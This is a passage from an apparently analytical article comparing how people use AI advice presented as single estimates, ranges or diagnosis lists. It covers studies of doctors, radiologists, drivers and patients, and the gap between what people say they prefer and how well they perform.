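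People who liked ranges and lists said the alternatives gave them choices, helped them rank what to consider first and acknowledged that another answer was possible. For the house, the single estimate was $650,000 and the range was $638,000 to $662,000. One person liked the room for bargaining and would ask for the top of the range to get a better price, or the bottom to sell quickly. Another didn't need an exact figure for diabetes, because a clearly high range was enough to show that they had to act.

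Participants who preferred a single answer found the extra information confusing. Unlikely entries in a list could make them doubt the AI's main answer. Some wanted to see the single estimate first and the range only on request, because they needed time to work out what the numbers meant. Some needed the researchers to explain the stated uncertainty.

Several comments suggest that people liked narrow ranges rather than ranges in general. One participant said a small range for diabetes risk made them more confident that the system had enough data. The house price range extended less than 2% on either side of the estimate, far narrower than most calibrated intervals for a single house. The researchers had filled the cards with made-up values, so nobody saw how wide a calibrated range would have been. Approval of a $24,000 range is weak evidence of how the same people would react to one of $150,000.

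### Expertise, stakes and feedback

The doctors in these experiments had expertise that online volunteers lack, but little depended on their answers. McDuff and colleagues paid their clinicians at market rates with no reward for accuracy, and the patients had received their diagnoses years before. In practice, a doctor who adds a rare disease to the list may have to order an unpleasant test for it. Adding a disease in an experiment has no such consequence, so experiments that score the length and coverage of lists probably make long lists look better than they are.

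The drivers had money at stake and found out every day how the estimates compared with their earnings. Three of the seven interviewed said that their first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the week. A half-hour online experiment can't detect such an effect. But a day's earnings are noisy feedback, and a driver who starts on a slow day may give up on a well-calibrated tool. Participants in the trials by Cresswell and colleagues got clearer feedback because they were shown the right answer immediately.

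Realistic conditions also make the comparisons harder to interpret. Each doctor in the AMIE experiment had a different conversation with the model, so no two saw exactly the same advice. In the field study, drivers could leave, and more left some versions than others, so by the end of the week the groups differed in who had stayed as well as in what they had seen. Only the radiologist experiment had a group that saw a single answer and nothing else from the model's list, and even there the model made different mistakes in each version.

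### Where preferences and performance disagree

The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, although radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were nearly ten points more accurate than those given the list. Staff ratings alone would therefore have given a hospital no reason to choose the step-by-step version. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers similarly offered to pay most for the display with ten labels, even though the conformal sets had raised their earnings more.

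Doctors who used AMIE said they felt more confident in their lists. That confidence was justified insofar as the lists contained the right diagnosis more often, but it would be misplaced if it extended to the first diagnosis on the list, which was right about as often after an ordinary search. The drivers did not rely most on the version they trusted most at the start. Asking people how much they trust advice is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do with it.

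*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* reports conversations with groups of patients and members of the public, who generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predicted risk was so that they could weigh their options. One representative of a group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare cancer, considered it "ethically mandatory" to share this information with patients who ask for it. These are stated preferences, and people who ask for an interval may still misread it, as many readers of the weather forecasts did. But patients may want to know how uncertain a prediction is even when knowing wouldn't change their treatment, and an experiment that measures only decisions would show no benefit from telling them.
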